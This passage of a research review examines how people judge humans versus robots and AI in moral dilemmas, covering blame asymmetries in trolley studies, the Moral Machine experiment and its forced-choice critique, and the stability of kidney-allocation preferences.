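| | Permissible | Impermissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 626 | 89 | 715 |
| Should not do it | 43 | 244 | 287 |
| Total | 669 | 333 | 1,002 |

Of the 333 people who called the act impermissible, 89 (27%) said the agent should do it, a combination that the formal logic of obligation rules out. The 43 people who called the act permissible but said the agent should not do it were consistent, since an act can be permissible and still be better avoided.

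Chen and Xie suggest that the duty to save four lives may override the prohibition on killing without removing it. Someone who thinks this way could sincerely say both that the repairman should divert the train and that doing so is forbidden. Chen and Xie also consider a psychological explanation, in which a fast process rules out the killing while a slower one compares the outcomes. Some participants may instead have taken "should" to mean "it would be better if", and some may have answered carelessly. Two yes-or-no questions cannot distinguish between these explanations, but 132 people (13% of the sample) answered the two questions differently, so researchers should not use "permissible" and "should" interchangeably.

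The comparison of agents also depends on which of the two questions participants answer. Their answers about permissibility showed no significant difference between the engineers and the robot without named programmers, while their answers to the "should" question showed the largest difference in the study.

### When one question affects the next

After the dilemma, participants rated how important several moral concerns were for judging human behaviour and for judging AI. One of these was purity, which involves disgust and avoiding contamination. Participants in all four groups gave purity more weight for AI than for humans, but the size of the gap depended on which agent they had just judged. It averaged 1.85 points after the repairman, 1.71 after the engineers, 1.55 after the programmed robot and 1.33 after the robot without named programmers. The gaps after the repairman (p = .002) and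 the engineers (p = .027) were significantly larger than the 1.33-point gap.

Chen and Xie did not plan this analysis in advance, so someone needs to repeat it. If it holds up, it complicates another of their results, that people who gave purity more weight were less likely to accept the sacrifice. Participants rated purity after the dilemma, which seems to have affected their ratings, so the result may not show a stable attitude influencing a judgement. Researchers could ask about general attitudes first, although those questions might then influence answers to the dilemma. Asking them in a separate session some days earlier would be safer.

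### Blaming a robot for doing nothing

When Chen and Xie compared the repairman with the robot, leaving out its programmers, they found no clear agent asymmetry, which is a difference in how people judge a human and a machine for the same act. Yet the mine-train story comes from research that is well known for finding this asymmetry and that also measured blame. In the 2015 experiment, people blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, and blamed a robot more for doing nothing.

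In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz examined this result in three online experiments, with drawings of a human, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a stationary AI. Participants learned what the agent had decided and said whether the decision was morally wrong. They then used a slider from "None at all" to "The most blame possible" to rate how much blame the agent deserved.

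In the first experiment, with 633 people, the human received an average of 47.9 points of blame for switching the train and 27.8 for not switching it, while the mechanical robot received 24.0 and 31.4. Judgements of wrongness did not show this asymmetry. The asymmetry in blame appeared when the story described the choice as whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", but not when it used "direct the train toward the single miner". Chen and Xie also asked about directing the train toward the single miner, which may have made them less likely to find a difference between the repairman and the robot. But Malle and Scheutz did not test whether the phrase affects judgements of permissibility.

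The second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the asymmetry, even with the neutral phrase. In the third, with 423 participants, the agent could stop the train by dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks. Without drawings, people gave the human 53.0 points for acting and 22.3 for not acting, and gave the robot 26.4 either way. Malle and Scheutz report p = .031 for this asymmetry, which seems to be one-sided; the more usual two-sided value would be about .06. With drawings, p was .08.

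They tentatively conclude that people judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a human, and that only a mechanical robot produces the asymmetry. This is plausible, but when they compared the two robots directly in the first experiment, the difference was not significant (p = .11).

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) provides better evidence, from closely matched experiments in Japan and the United States. The researchers asked whether the act was permissible before revealing the agent's decision, and asked about blame afterwards. In the second experiment, which used the version with the cart, they analysed answers from 1,134 people. Participants blamed the human and the robot almost equally for acting (41.2 and 42.4), but blamed the robot more for doing nothing (23.7, compared with 14.3 for the human). The pattern did not differ significantly between the countries,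 although the American results were not significant on their own. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of studies with more than 3,000 US participants in which the asymmetry was small, averaging a quarter of a standard deviation.

Permissibility followed a different pattern. Among Americans, 54.8% would permit the robot to act and 56.8% would permit the human, compared with 50.6% and 39.7% among Japanese participants. Komatsu and colleagues had expected culture to affect norms more than blame, because people in different countries learn different norms but reason about causes and intentions in similar ways. Their first experiment supported this less well. Japanese participants were again more permissive of the robot than of the human, but so were Americans in the 2015 data (73.5% and 65.4%), though that difference could easily have been chance in a sample of only 127 people.

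Malle and colleagues published a larger set of thirteen studies in 2025. According to Chen and Xie's summary, people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas but blame humans less for doing nothing. The most consistent finding is therefore more about whom people excuse than about what they want robots to do. Someone can believe that both the repairman and the robot should save the four miners, yet sympathise with a repairman who could not bring himself to kill anyone. It may be harder to imagine a robot in the same position. This would explain why the asymmetry in Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment grew to almost 17 points among participants who had called acting permissible and then learned that the agent did nothing.

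### People who will not blame a robot

Some participants reject moral questions about artificial agents. In the first experiment by Malle and Scheutz, 35.5% said in their explanations that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame, and 16.9% said the same about wrongness. Some wrote, for example, that a robot has no moral capacities or that its programmers were responsible. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 18.2% objected when explaining their blame ratings, but only 4.6% did when explaining their answers about permissibility. This difference makes sense, because a robot can follow a rule even if it can't deserve criticism for breaking it.

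Many participants who object to the idea of blaming a robot set the blame slider to zero. A zero can therefore mean that the participant thinks the robot did nothing wrong or that nobody can sensibly blame a robot, and an average mixes the two. When Malle and Scheutz showed participants a single drawing, the mechanical robot seemed to attract less blame than the human (27.8 against 38.7), but this pattern disappeared when they excluded the objectors.

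Excluding participants who object to blaming robots also undermines random assignment. Participants who read about a human never had the chance to raise that objection, so the human group still includes people who would have, and the two groups are no longer comparable. A researcher could instead offer everyone the answer "this agent is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame", report how many chose it, and publish the results with and without those participants.

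### Lifeguards, doctors and scarce resources

The sacrificial dilemma may be a poor test of whether people apply different norms to humans and AI. Kneer and Viehoff argued in 2025 that people's expectations of the two are unlikely to differ in standard versions, because most people already favour saving the larger number. Chen and Xie report that when Kneer and Viehoff asked about allocating scarce resources, people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness above total welfare. Kneer and Viehoff call such a difference an agent-type value fork. This finding conflicts with the popular idea that people want machines to be more utilitarian than humans.

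Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, reached a similar result with a different story. They pointed out that in the trolley dilemma the agent has to act to save more people, so a preference for utilitarian robots could be a dislike of robots that do nothing. To rule this out, they made both options actions. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, everyone falls into the water, and a lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters.

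In the first study by Sundvall and colleagues, 216 Finnish-speaking adults approved more of saving the fisherman than of saving the motorboaters. The difference was about 1 point on a seven-point scale when the lifeguard was a robot, and a non-significant 0.3 points when the lifeguard was human. The pattern recurred in a web survey of about 19,000 people, but reversed in a later study in which all the victims were equally guilty or equally innocent. Sundvall and colleagues concluded that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm is most prominent in the story, and that the difference is largest when the robot breaks that norm.

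Their robots' appearance and intelligence also mattered. Participants disapproved more strongly when an android saved the motorboaters than when a human did, whether or not the android could think independently. They judged a floating drone more harshly only when it had human-like intelligence. In the mine-train experiments, by contrast, Malle and Scheutz had found that people treated the humanoid robot more like a human.

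The disagreement may be partly because the two teams measured different things. Malle and Scheutz asked about blame, while Sundvall and colleagues averaged five items, including whether the decision was "morally acceptable", "morally wrong" and "irresponsible". People's answers to the five items were consistent with one another (alpha was .86 in the first study), but the items combine at least two of Malle's classes of judgement. The average shows that people disapproved of the robot's decision, but not whether they thought the decision broke a rule or the robot deserved criticism.

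Several of the same researchers later studied end-of-life decisions. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less when an AI doctor withdrew life support than when a human doctor did, whether the AI made the decision or only recommended it. The asymmetry disappeared when the doctor kept life support on. It also disappeared in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's demand. Laakasuo and colleagues think the patient's autonomy may be important here, since most of their other cases involved unconscious or comatose patients. Some of the asymmetry came from participants' belief that the AI was less competent and harder to understand.

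People judged a machine more harshly for failing to intervene in the mine scenario, but for ending treatment in the hospital scenario. Whether people judge machines more harshly than humans therefore depends on the situation and on what the machine does or fails to do.

### Experiments that found no asymmetry

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group or an AI-driven robot, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants gave the three agents fairly similar ratings for wrongness and blame. They blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not, the reverse of the usual moral luck effect. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense the danger of letting the humans behind the robot escape blame once someone has been hurt.

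In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) described accidents and decisions in driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, whether human or machine. These stories made it clear who had done something wrong. People may have more room to treat the agents differently in a true dilemma, where neither choice is clearly wrong.

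The same experiment can find a difference between judgements of humans and robots on one moral question but not on another. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared judgements of a human pilot and a robot pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. It found no significant difference in how wrong participants thought the action was (p = .207), but a large difference in how morally responsible they thought the pilot was. The difference in responsibility was 1.22 standard deviations in Germany, about twice the 0.62 in the United States. "Responsibility" is an ambiguous term that most moral psychologists have abandoned, so participants may have understood the question differently as well as judged the robot differently.

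### Telling participants what a robot knows and wants

Stuart and Kneer think people blame robots partly because they attribute mental states to robots. Their participants were about as willing to call the robot reckless as they were to call the human reckless. They also declined to treat the robot's knowledge as merely metaphorical when given that option. Similarly, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) examines perceived agency and experience as reasons people sometimes judge machines more as they judge humans.

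However, the researcher may have written those mental states into the story. In a vignette, the researcher might write that a robot knew its route would destroy a garden and did not care, or only that it took the route and destroyed the garden. Readers of the first version do not have to decide whether the robot has a mind.

*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments. The researchers compared actions with good consequences to actions with bad ones. When the vignettes described the agent's mental states, participants held both the human and the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. They also thought the human had acted more intentionally when the consequences were bad, but they saw no such difference for the robot.

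The researchers then removed the mental-state descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility. The result reversed, and participants now gave both agents higher ratings of intentionality and praise when the consequences were good than when they were bad. The researchers suggest that people give an agent the benefit of the doubt when nothing in the story indicates bad motives. Readers of the original vignette could not easily do this because it stated the motive.

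The researchers both clarified the responsibility question and removed the descriptions, so it is hard to know why the responsibility ratings reversed. When an outcome is good, "responsible" could mean that the agent caused it or that the agent deserves credit, so the clearer question may have had an effect by itself. The reversal in intentionality ratings is easier to attribute to removing the descriptions, because the clarification concerned responsibility. Removing them also eliminated the difference between how people judged the human's intentions and the robot's.

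This also matters for the train experiments. In Komatsu and colleagues' story, the robot "recognizes" that the four miners will die if the train stays on its path, and "decides" what to do. These words keep the human and robot versions parallel, but they also imply that the robot has a mind. The extra blame that people assign to a robot for doing nothing might be smaller if participants read only that the train continued and the robot did not operate the switch.

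### Which differences survive a change of wording

The finding that people place extra blame on a machine that does nothing has the best support. It has appeared in two countries and in two versions of the dilemma, and Malle and colleagues found it again in their thirteen studies. But the effect is small, one experiment failed to reproduce it, and drawing attention to the victim can remove it. It is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how people will react to every kind of AI failure.

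The evidence that people find the same act more wrong when a machine does it is weaker. The three later experiments by Malle and Scheutz did not reproduce the asymmetry in wrongness found in 2015, and the comparisons of risky agents and of pilots did not find one either. The rescue and end-of-life experiments show that people disapprove of some machine decisions, but Sundvall and colleagues' combined score does not show whether wrongness alone would differ. Differences in permissibility depend on the country and the type of dilemma, and the evidence for an effect of mentioning programmers so far comes from one experiment. The differences in intentionality and responsibility between good and bad outcomes disappeared when the description changed.

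Questions using "permissible" and "wrong" gave clearly different results when researchers asked them at different times and with yes-or-no answers, but similar results when researchers asked both after the act and with rating scales. A study that reports a difference between a norm judgement and a wrongness judgement should therefore specify the timing and the response format as well as the word.

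In the hiring study, the researcher could first ask participants whether an employer may use the algorithm, then describe an unfair rejection and ask about blame. She could randomly assign people to judge the algorithm, its engineers or a human recruiter, and mention the engineers to only half of those who judge the algorithm. She should also write one version in which the algorithm "decided" to reject an applicant it "knew" to be qualified, and another in which it gave the applicant a low score. If people blame the algorithm more than the recruiter only in the first version, the difference depends on those verbs, and she should not report that the public blames hiring algorithms more than people.

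## Choosing the situations people respond to

The researcher studying the hiring algorithm also has to choose a situation for her participants to judge. She could ask them to choose which of two equally qualified applicants the algorithm should reject, describe an ordinary week of screening, put them in a simulated recruiter's office, or have them screen applications for a real job. These are examples of the four main kinds of material.

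| Material | What the researcher controls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemma | Who is at risk, how many they are, and what each option leads to | Uncertainty, other ways out, any cost to the participant |
| Everyday vignette | The agent's motives, the act and its result | Time pressure, and details that participants then fill in for themselves |
| Virtual reality | What participants see and hear, their viewpoint, the time they have | Real harm, since participants know that nobody will get hurt |
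| Real decision | The options, and what participants believe is at stake | Serious harm, which researchers cannot ethically allow |

Dilemmas are the easiest situations to control, because the researcher can change one fact and hold the others fixed, but they are the least like the decisions most people make. Much of the debate about this trade-off concerns self-driving cars, and one experiment in particular.

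### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of two outcomes. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

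In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) explain that they needed a public website to reach enough people. Earlier surveys had tested one or two preferences at a time, such as whether people would save more lives or younger ones. Combining a dozen preferences produces millions of possible scenarios, and comparing countries requires many respondents in each.

The website generated dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was completely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six features: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number. In every dilemma the program also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included a baby, an executive,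 a homeless person and a dog. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so users almost never saw the same one twice.

The team collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, using a site that eventually ran in ten languages. People took part because the site had gone viral, not because the team selected them, and only 492,921 completed an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not match any country's population. They think it probably resembles the internet-connected, technically minded people who are most likely to buy self-driving cars early, but such cars could also hit people outside that group.

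Other researchers have since used the data to build voting systems for machine decisions, and similar dilemmas to score AI systems.

### From clicks to preferences

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate each feature's influence. For age, the estimate is:

*effect of age = probability that the car spares young characters − probability that it spares old ones*

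Awad and colleagues averaged this difference over all the other features. Because the features varied independently, a preference for larger groups, for example, should not distort the estimate for age. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the nine results.

| Preference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 |
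| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

When a dilemma sets young characters against old ones, a difference of 0.49 means that users spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. It does not mean that 75% of users favour the young. The figure would be the same whether three quarters of users always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or every user spared the young in three dilemmas out of four, and a policymaker might care a great deal which is true.

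Awad and colleagues describe the three largest preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics and compare them with the rules that a German government commission proposed for automated driving in 2017. The commission also put human life above animal life, and it left open whether cars may sacrifice a few people to save many. But it prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not think governments must follow public opinion on this point, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a self-driving car kills a child in such a situation.

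### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar results on all nine preferences into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories it once governed.

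The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and much stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for fit characters. The three clusters hardly differed in how much they favoured pedestrians over passengers, or people crossing legally over jaywalkers. These comparisons are relative, so a weaker preference for the young in one cluster does not mean that people there would save the old.

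Individual characteristics mattered much less. None of the six in the optional survey reversed any preference. For example, men and women both favoured saving women, though women did so more strongly.

Respondents in more individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger group. Those in countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and those in more economically unequal countries treated rich and poor characters more unequally. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its respondents' choices tended to differ from those of US respondents (correlation of 0.49).

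Awad and colleagues take these patterns as support for the platform's external validity, or how far its results hold outside the study. The patterns do make it unlikely that users clicked at random. But volunteers can reflect some of their country's culture and still differ from other people there, and a correlation with economic inequality does not show what anyone would accept from a real car.

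### Letting people ask for equal treatment

Moral Machine users could not say that the car should ignore a feature. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this hides a widespread wish for equal treatment. If the website had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but they would not have shown that people want racist cars.

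In their first study, Bigman and Gray analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about how self-driving cars should be programmed. Each question dealt with one feature, such as age. One randomly chosen group had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

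The two-option group largely reproduced the Moral Machine's results, but adding the third option changed the results. In a second study with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded that option so that the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the feature. The last two columns show how many people chose equal treatment in each study.

| Feature | Forced choice | Equal treatment, study 1 | Equal treatment, study 2 |
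|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 96.1% save the young | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number | 99.6% save more people | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Large majorities in the second study also wanted cars to ignore fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was jaywalking, where 53.1% preferred to save people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One used only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also used age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car.

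### How forced choice can create a majority

For example, suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people, 700 want the car to ignore age, 200 want it to favour the young and 100 want it to favour the old. The researcher offers only the last two answers, and the 700 split 60 to 40 between them.

| What people want | Number of people | Forced to choose: save the young | Forced to choose: save the old |
|---|---|---|---|
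| Ignore age | 700 | 420 | 280 |
| Favour the young | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Favour the old | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |

Only 20% of respondents want a car that favours the young, but the researcher would report that 62% favour sparing them. She would get the same result from a population in which 620 people wanted to favour the young, 380 the old, and nobody wanted equality. Surveying more people would not help her distinguish the two populations.

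Even the direction of the result could be wrong. If the 700 instead split 40% for the young and 60% for the old, only 480 people in total would choose the young, and the researcher would report a 52% majority for the old. Yet among the people who want age to count, twice as many favour the young as favour the old.

Bigman and Gray's figures suggest that people who wanted equal treatment would split much more unevenly than 60 to 40 if forced to choose between young and old. When equal treatment was an option, 22.2% chose to save the young and 0.5% the old. If those respondents would have answered the same way without that option, about 96% of the people who wanted equal treatment would have chosen the young when forced, so their forced answers are not random. Many people seem to believe both that a car should ignore age and that, if it cannot, it should save the child. It would be a mistake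 to report their forced choices as evidence that they want cars to consider age.

### The reply from the Moral Machine team

In their 2020 reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that the method affects the results, but point out that Moral Machine users could still ignore age, because every dilemma varied at least one other feature. For instance, someone who always kept the car on course would have saved the young and the old equally often over many dilemmas. If millions of people had done this, the estimated preference for the young would have been close to zero.

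This is a fair point about the size of the effect. If the 700 in the invented survey had split evenly, the difference would have shrunk from 24 percentage points to 10, the gap between the 200 and the 100. But working out such a strategy is a lot to expect of users, and the strategy does not help with people who want age ignored yet would save a child if they had to choose.

Awad and colleagues also criticise the wording of Bigman and Gray's first study. Only the two unequal options mentioned killing, though the equal option could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the second study, which used more neutral wording, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions. The samples differed too, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Most people in the second study still wanted cars to ignore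 age.

The team then described unpublished data from nine sliders that users could adjust after finishing their 13 dilemmas. Each slider showed how much one feature should matter, and the midpoint meant that it should not matter at all. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the four strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. For gender, fitness, protecting pedestrians and staying on course, the most common answer was the midpoint. Social status was the one clear reversal, as users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose to treat everyone equally on the sliders.

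However, each slider started at a position the website had estimated from the user's earlier choices. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may not have wanted to contradict themselves. The midpoint also had no label, so some users may not have realised it meant equal treatment. A better test would start every slider at a random position, label the midpoint, and show the sliders to half of the participants before the dilemmas.

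### What equal treatment would mean

When a car has to hit one of several people, it cannot simply "treat people equally". Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should have no influence on the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing whom to hit, but the car still needs a rule for making the choice.

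Suppose a car is heading towards a woman and could swerve into a man. The car could choose at random, which would give each of them an even chance of surviving. It could also always stay on course, which would kill the woman, or alternate between staying on course and swerving from one accident to the next. All three rules ignore gender, but someone who thinks equality means equal chances would accept only the first. With three people on one side and one on the other, choosing at random would kill the larger group half the time, which very few people seem to want.

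The researchers tested three dilemmas, about age, status and gender. They wrote three versions of each, with random choice, alternation or staying on course as the third option. Participants mostly preferred the impartial options, and staying on course was the most popular of these. Earlier research had suggested that people like random choice, but these results indicate that people in those studies may have chosen it because it was the only impartial option available. The third option therefore needs to be written as carefully as the first two, since "treat equally" leaves participants to guess what the car will do.

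### Judging one crash and choosing a rule

Some critics think that data of this kind should not guide policy, however well researchers collect them. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that an algorithm is a policy, which people cannot judge by looking at a single crash. A user who saves one baby instead of one elderly person may not notice what would happen if every car followed the same rule.

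Jaques asks readers to imagine a supermarket car park under that rule. Children could run around safely, but cars swerving to avoid them would endanger every older shopper, and older people would lose access to public places. Similarly, if cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid pedestrians in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road. A rule against protecting jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for a minor offence. Thinking about rules also brings up options that the dilemmas exclude, such as guardrails and better crossings.

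The car park example depends on such emergencies being common. If they are very rare, older shoppers would face little extra danger, although they might still object to a rule that ranks their lives below others. The general point about measurement is harder to answer. Bigman and Gray partly addressed it by asking how cars should be programmed, which may be another reason their results differed from the Moral Machine's. But they did not tell participants the effects of each rule over many years, which Jaques wants people to consider.

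A related objection is that respondents' preferences can conflict with human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and prohibits discrimination in securing it. A rule that always sacrificed older people would arguably breach the convention even if every respondent approved of it. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids programming cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics.

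In their chapter, Paulo and colleagues defend such surveys against the philosopher John Harris, who dismissed the Moral Machine as useless. Harris argued that its designers ignored the law, and cited an English case from 1884 in which shipwrecked sailors faced murder charges for killing and eating a cabin boy. Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors acted in an immediate emergency, while lawmakers can decide in advance how cars should respond to a class of accidents. Laws also change, and in a democracy the public's preferences may influence them as long as the new laws respect constitutional rights.

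Harris also objected that majorities can be wrong. Paulo and colleagues agree, but note that philosophers can be wrong too, and that research has not found their intuitions less affected than other people's by the order or framing of cases. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's designers, has said the team never meant to use a poll to decide what cars should do.

This argument defends collecting moral preferences but leaves the method open to criticism. Paulo and colleagues accept that forced choice may have distorted the results and want future studies to correct this. If the public is consulted to learn which rules people would accept, a survey that cannot distinguish a wish for equality from a preference for the young does not serve that purpose.

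The choice between cases and rules can also affect how people appear to feel about AI. In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) showed participants fifteen crashes in which a driver had already decided whom to hit. Participants rated each decision from one to five stars, and those who read about an AI driver gave much the same ratings as those who read about a human. But participants were more negative about AI when asked whether it was acceptable to let such drivers make ethical decisions. In answering this general question, they gave weight to what they thought society wanted, unless the instructions told them to leave that aside. A researcher who asked only the general question might have mistaken people's beliefs about what others wanted for their own aversion to AI.

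### How far the dilemmas resemble real life

The Moral Machine showed users exactly who each character was and who would die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. In the accepted manuscript, they also write that preferences may change once self-driving cars start killing people and the public learns who the victims were.

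The psychologists Christopher Bauman, Peter McGraw and colleagues made a broader case against sacrificial dilemmas in *Revisiting External Validity* (2014). They argued that people often find these stories funny, and that the stories are unlike the moral situations people usually face and may not engage the same psychological processes. If so, even a precise estimate from 40 million decisions could be a poor guide to how people would judge a fatal accident in their own town.

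Paulo and colleagues describe a possible defence of using unlikely cases. Philosophers often care less about the answer to one strange case than about the difference between answers to two similar cases. People's different answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, for example, need an explanation even though neither event is likely. The Moral Machine also relied on contrasts, so this defence could apply to it with small changes to the design. But contrasts are better suited to finding out which features influence a judgement than to predicting how strong that influence would be on a real road.

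*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared hypothetical and real choices. One group of participants stood in front of two cages and had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button. If they did nothing, five mice would apparently receive a painful shock. If they pressed it, one other mouse would receive the shock instead. No mice actually received a shock. In this group, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only read about the choice said they would.

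This gap is a smaller problem for studies that use dilemmas than the finding, mentioned earlier, that people's answers to traditional dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. Researchers could correct for a constant gap, but not for answers that don't predict behaviour at all. Still, studies can give people real decisions only if the consequences are small, and shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person. Some participants may also have suspected that the shocks were fake.

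Virtual reality can make the stakes appear larger. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko cite a 2012 experiment by Navarrete and colleagues, who put participants inside a simulated trolley problem and found that more than 90% saved the larger group. In Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's own study, only about 65% of participants gave answers consistent with saving more lives on three check questions. In pilot interviews, a few people who had answered otherwise said they had misunderstood the task, and more admitted to answering untruthfully because they feared someone was monitoring them. The two studies' tasks differed too much to show that virtual reality caused the gap, but the interviews suggest that some apparent moral disagreement in simple picture surveys is confusion or caution.

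Researchers can also make the material more realistic by dropping fatal dilemmas. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) argue that research on self-driving cars should concentrate on ordinary driving decisions. They build their scenarios around three things that people may consider: the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver follows the rules, and what happens as a result. A vignette might describe a considerate or selfish driver who stops at a red light or runs it, and then arrives safely or hits another car. By varying the three separately, researchers can find out how much each one matters and whether they interact.

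In *Morality on the road* (2025), Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues tried this with 274 people who had advanced training in philosophy. All three factors affected how acceptable participants found the driver's conduct, and some interacted. Whether participants favoured a moral theory based on consequences, duties or virtues made no detectable difference to how they weighed the factors. This suggests that people who disagree about moral theory may agree about everyday driving, though the general public might weigh the factors differently.

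These vignettes give participants far more of the information people normally use to judge one another than the Moral Machine did, but their results are harder to apply to machines. A self-driving car can obey a red light or cause a crash, but a researcher who wants to vary its character or intentions must first decide what would count as a car's character or intentions.

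## Checking whether answers are stable and how people reached them

Most of the studies described so far asked each question once, so they tested neither the stability assumption nor the deliberation assumption, though researchers can test both. Some of the most detailed evidence on stability concerns how hospitals should decide which patient receives a donated kidney when several need one. Computer scientists have proposed training AI systems on people's answers to this question, so it matters whether those answers stay the same over time.

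### Asking the same question for two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make them harder to recognise. In one of these, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese.

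The researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picked Patient A in eight sessions out of ten was 80% stable. Stability was about 99% when nearly all participants agreed on who should get the kidney, and between 86% and 90% in the four comparisons that divided them most. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people analysed changed their answer to at least one repeated comparison. Accidental clicks probably explain few of these changes, because that study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

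These percentages slightly overstate how stable the participants' answers were. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin in every session would average about 62% over ten answers, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. The samples were also small, and most participants were based in the United States. Boerstler and colleagues analysed data from 19 of the 30 people they recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 for the second, leaving out anyone who gave fewer than half of the 600 answers.

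People changed their answers mainly when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and added the weights into a priority score for each patient. In the contested comparisons of the second study, a wider gap between the two patients' scores went with more stable answers (rank correlation of 0.54). Part of this correlation may result from the method, since the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same repeated answers. Response times also support the link between close choices and changed answers. In the comparison above, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, while the others took 9.1, so haste was not the obvious cause of the changes.

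The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, for two reasons. First, 60 answers are too few to recover a rule exactly, so even when the researchers trained models on the answers of an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly, two sessions agreed on only 88% to 89%. Second, the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, so they had far more data than the models of single sessions.

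### What a 10% departure rate does

Suppose a doctor has a settled preference about every pair of patients, but each answer she gives departs from it 10% of the time, for no particular reason. In two sessions, her answers to the same question will differ if she departs from her preference in exactly one of them:

*0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18*

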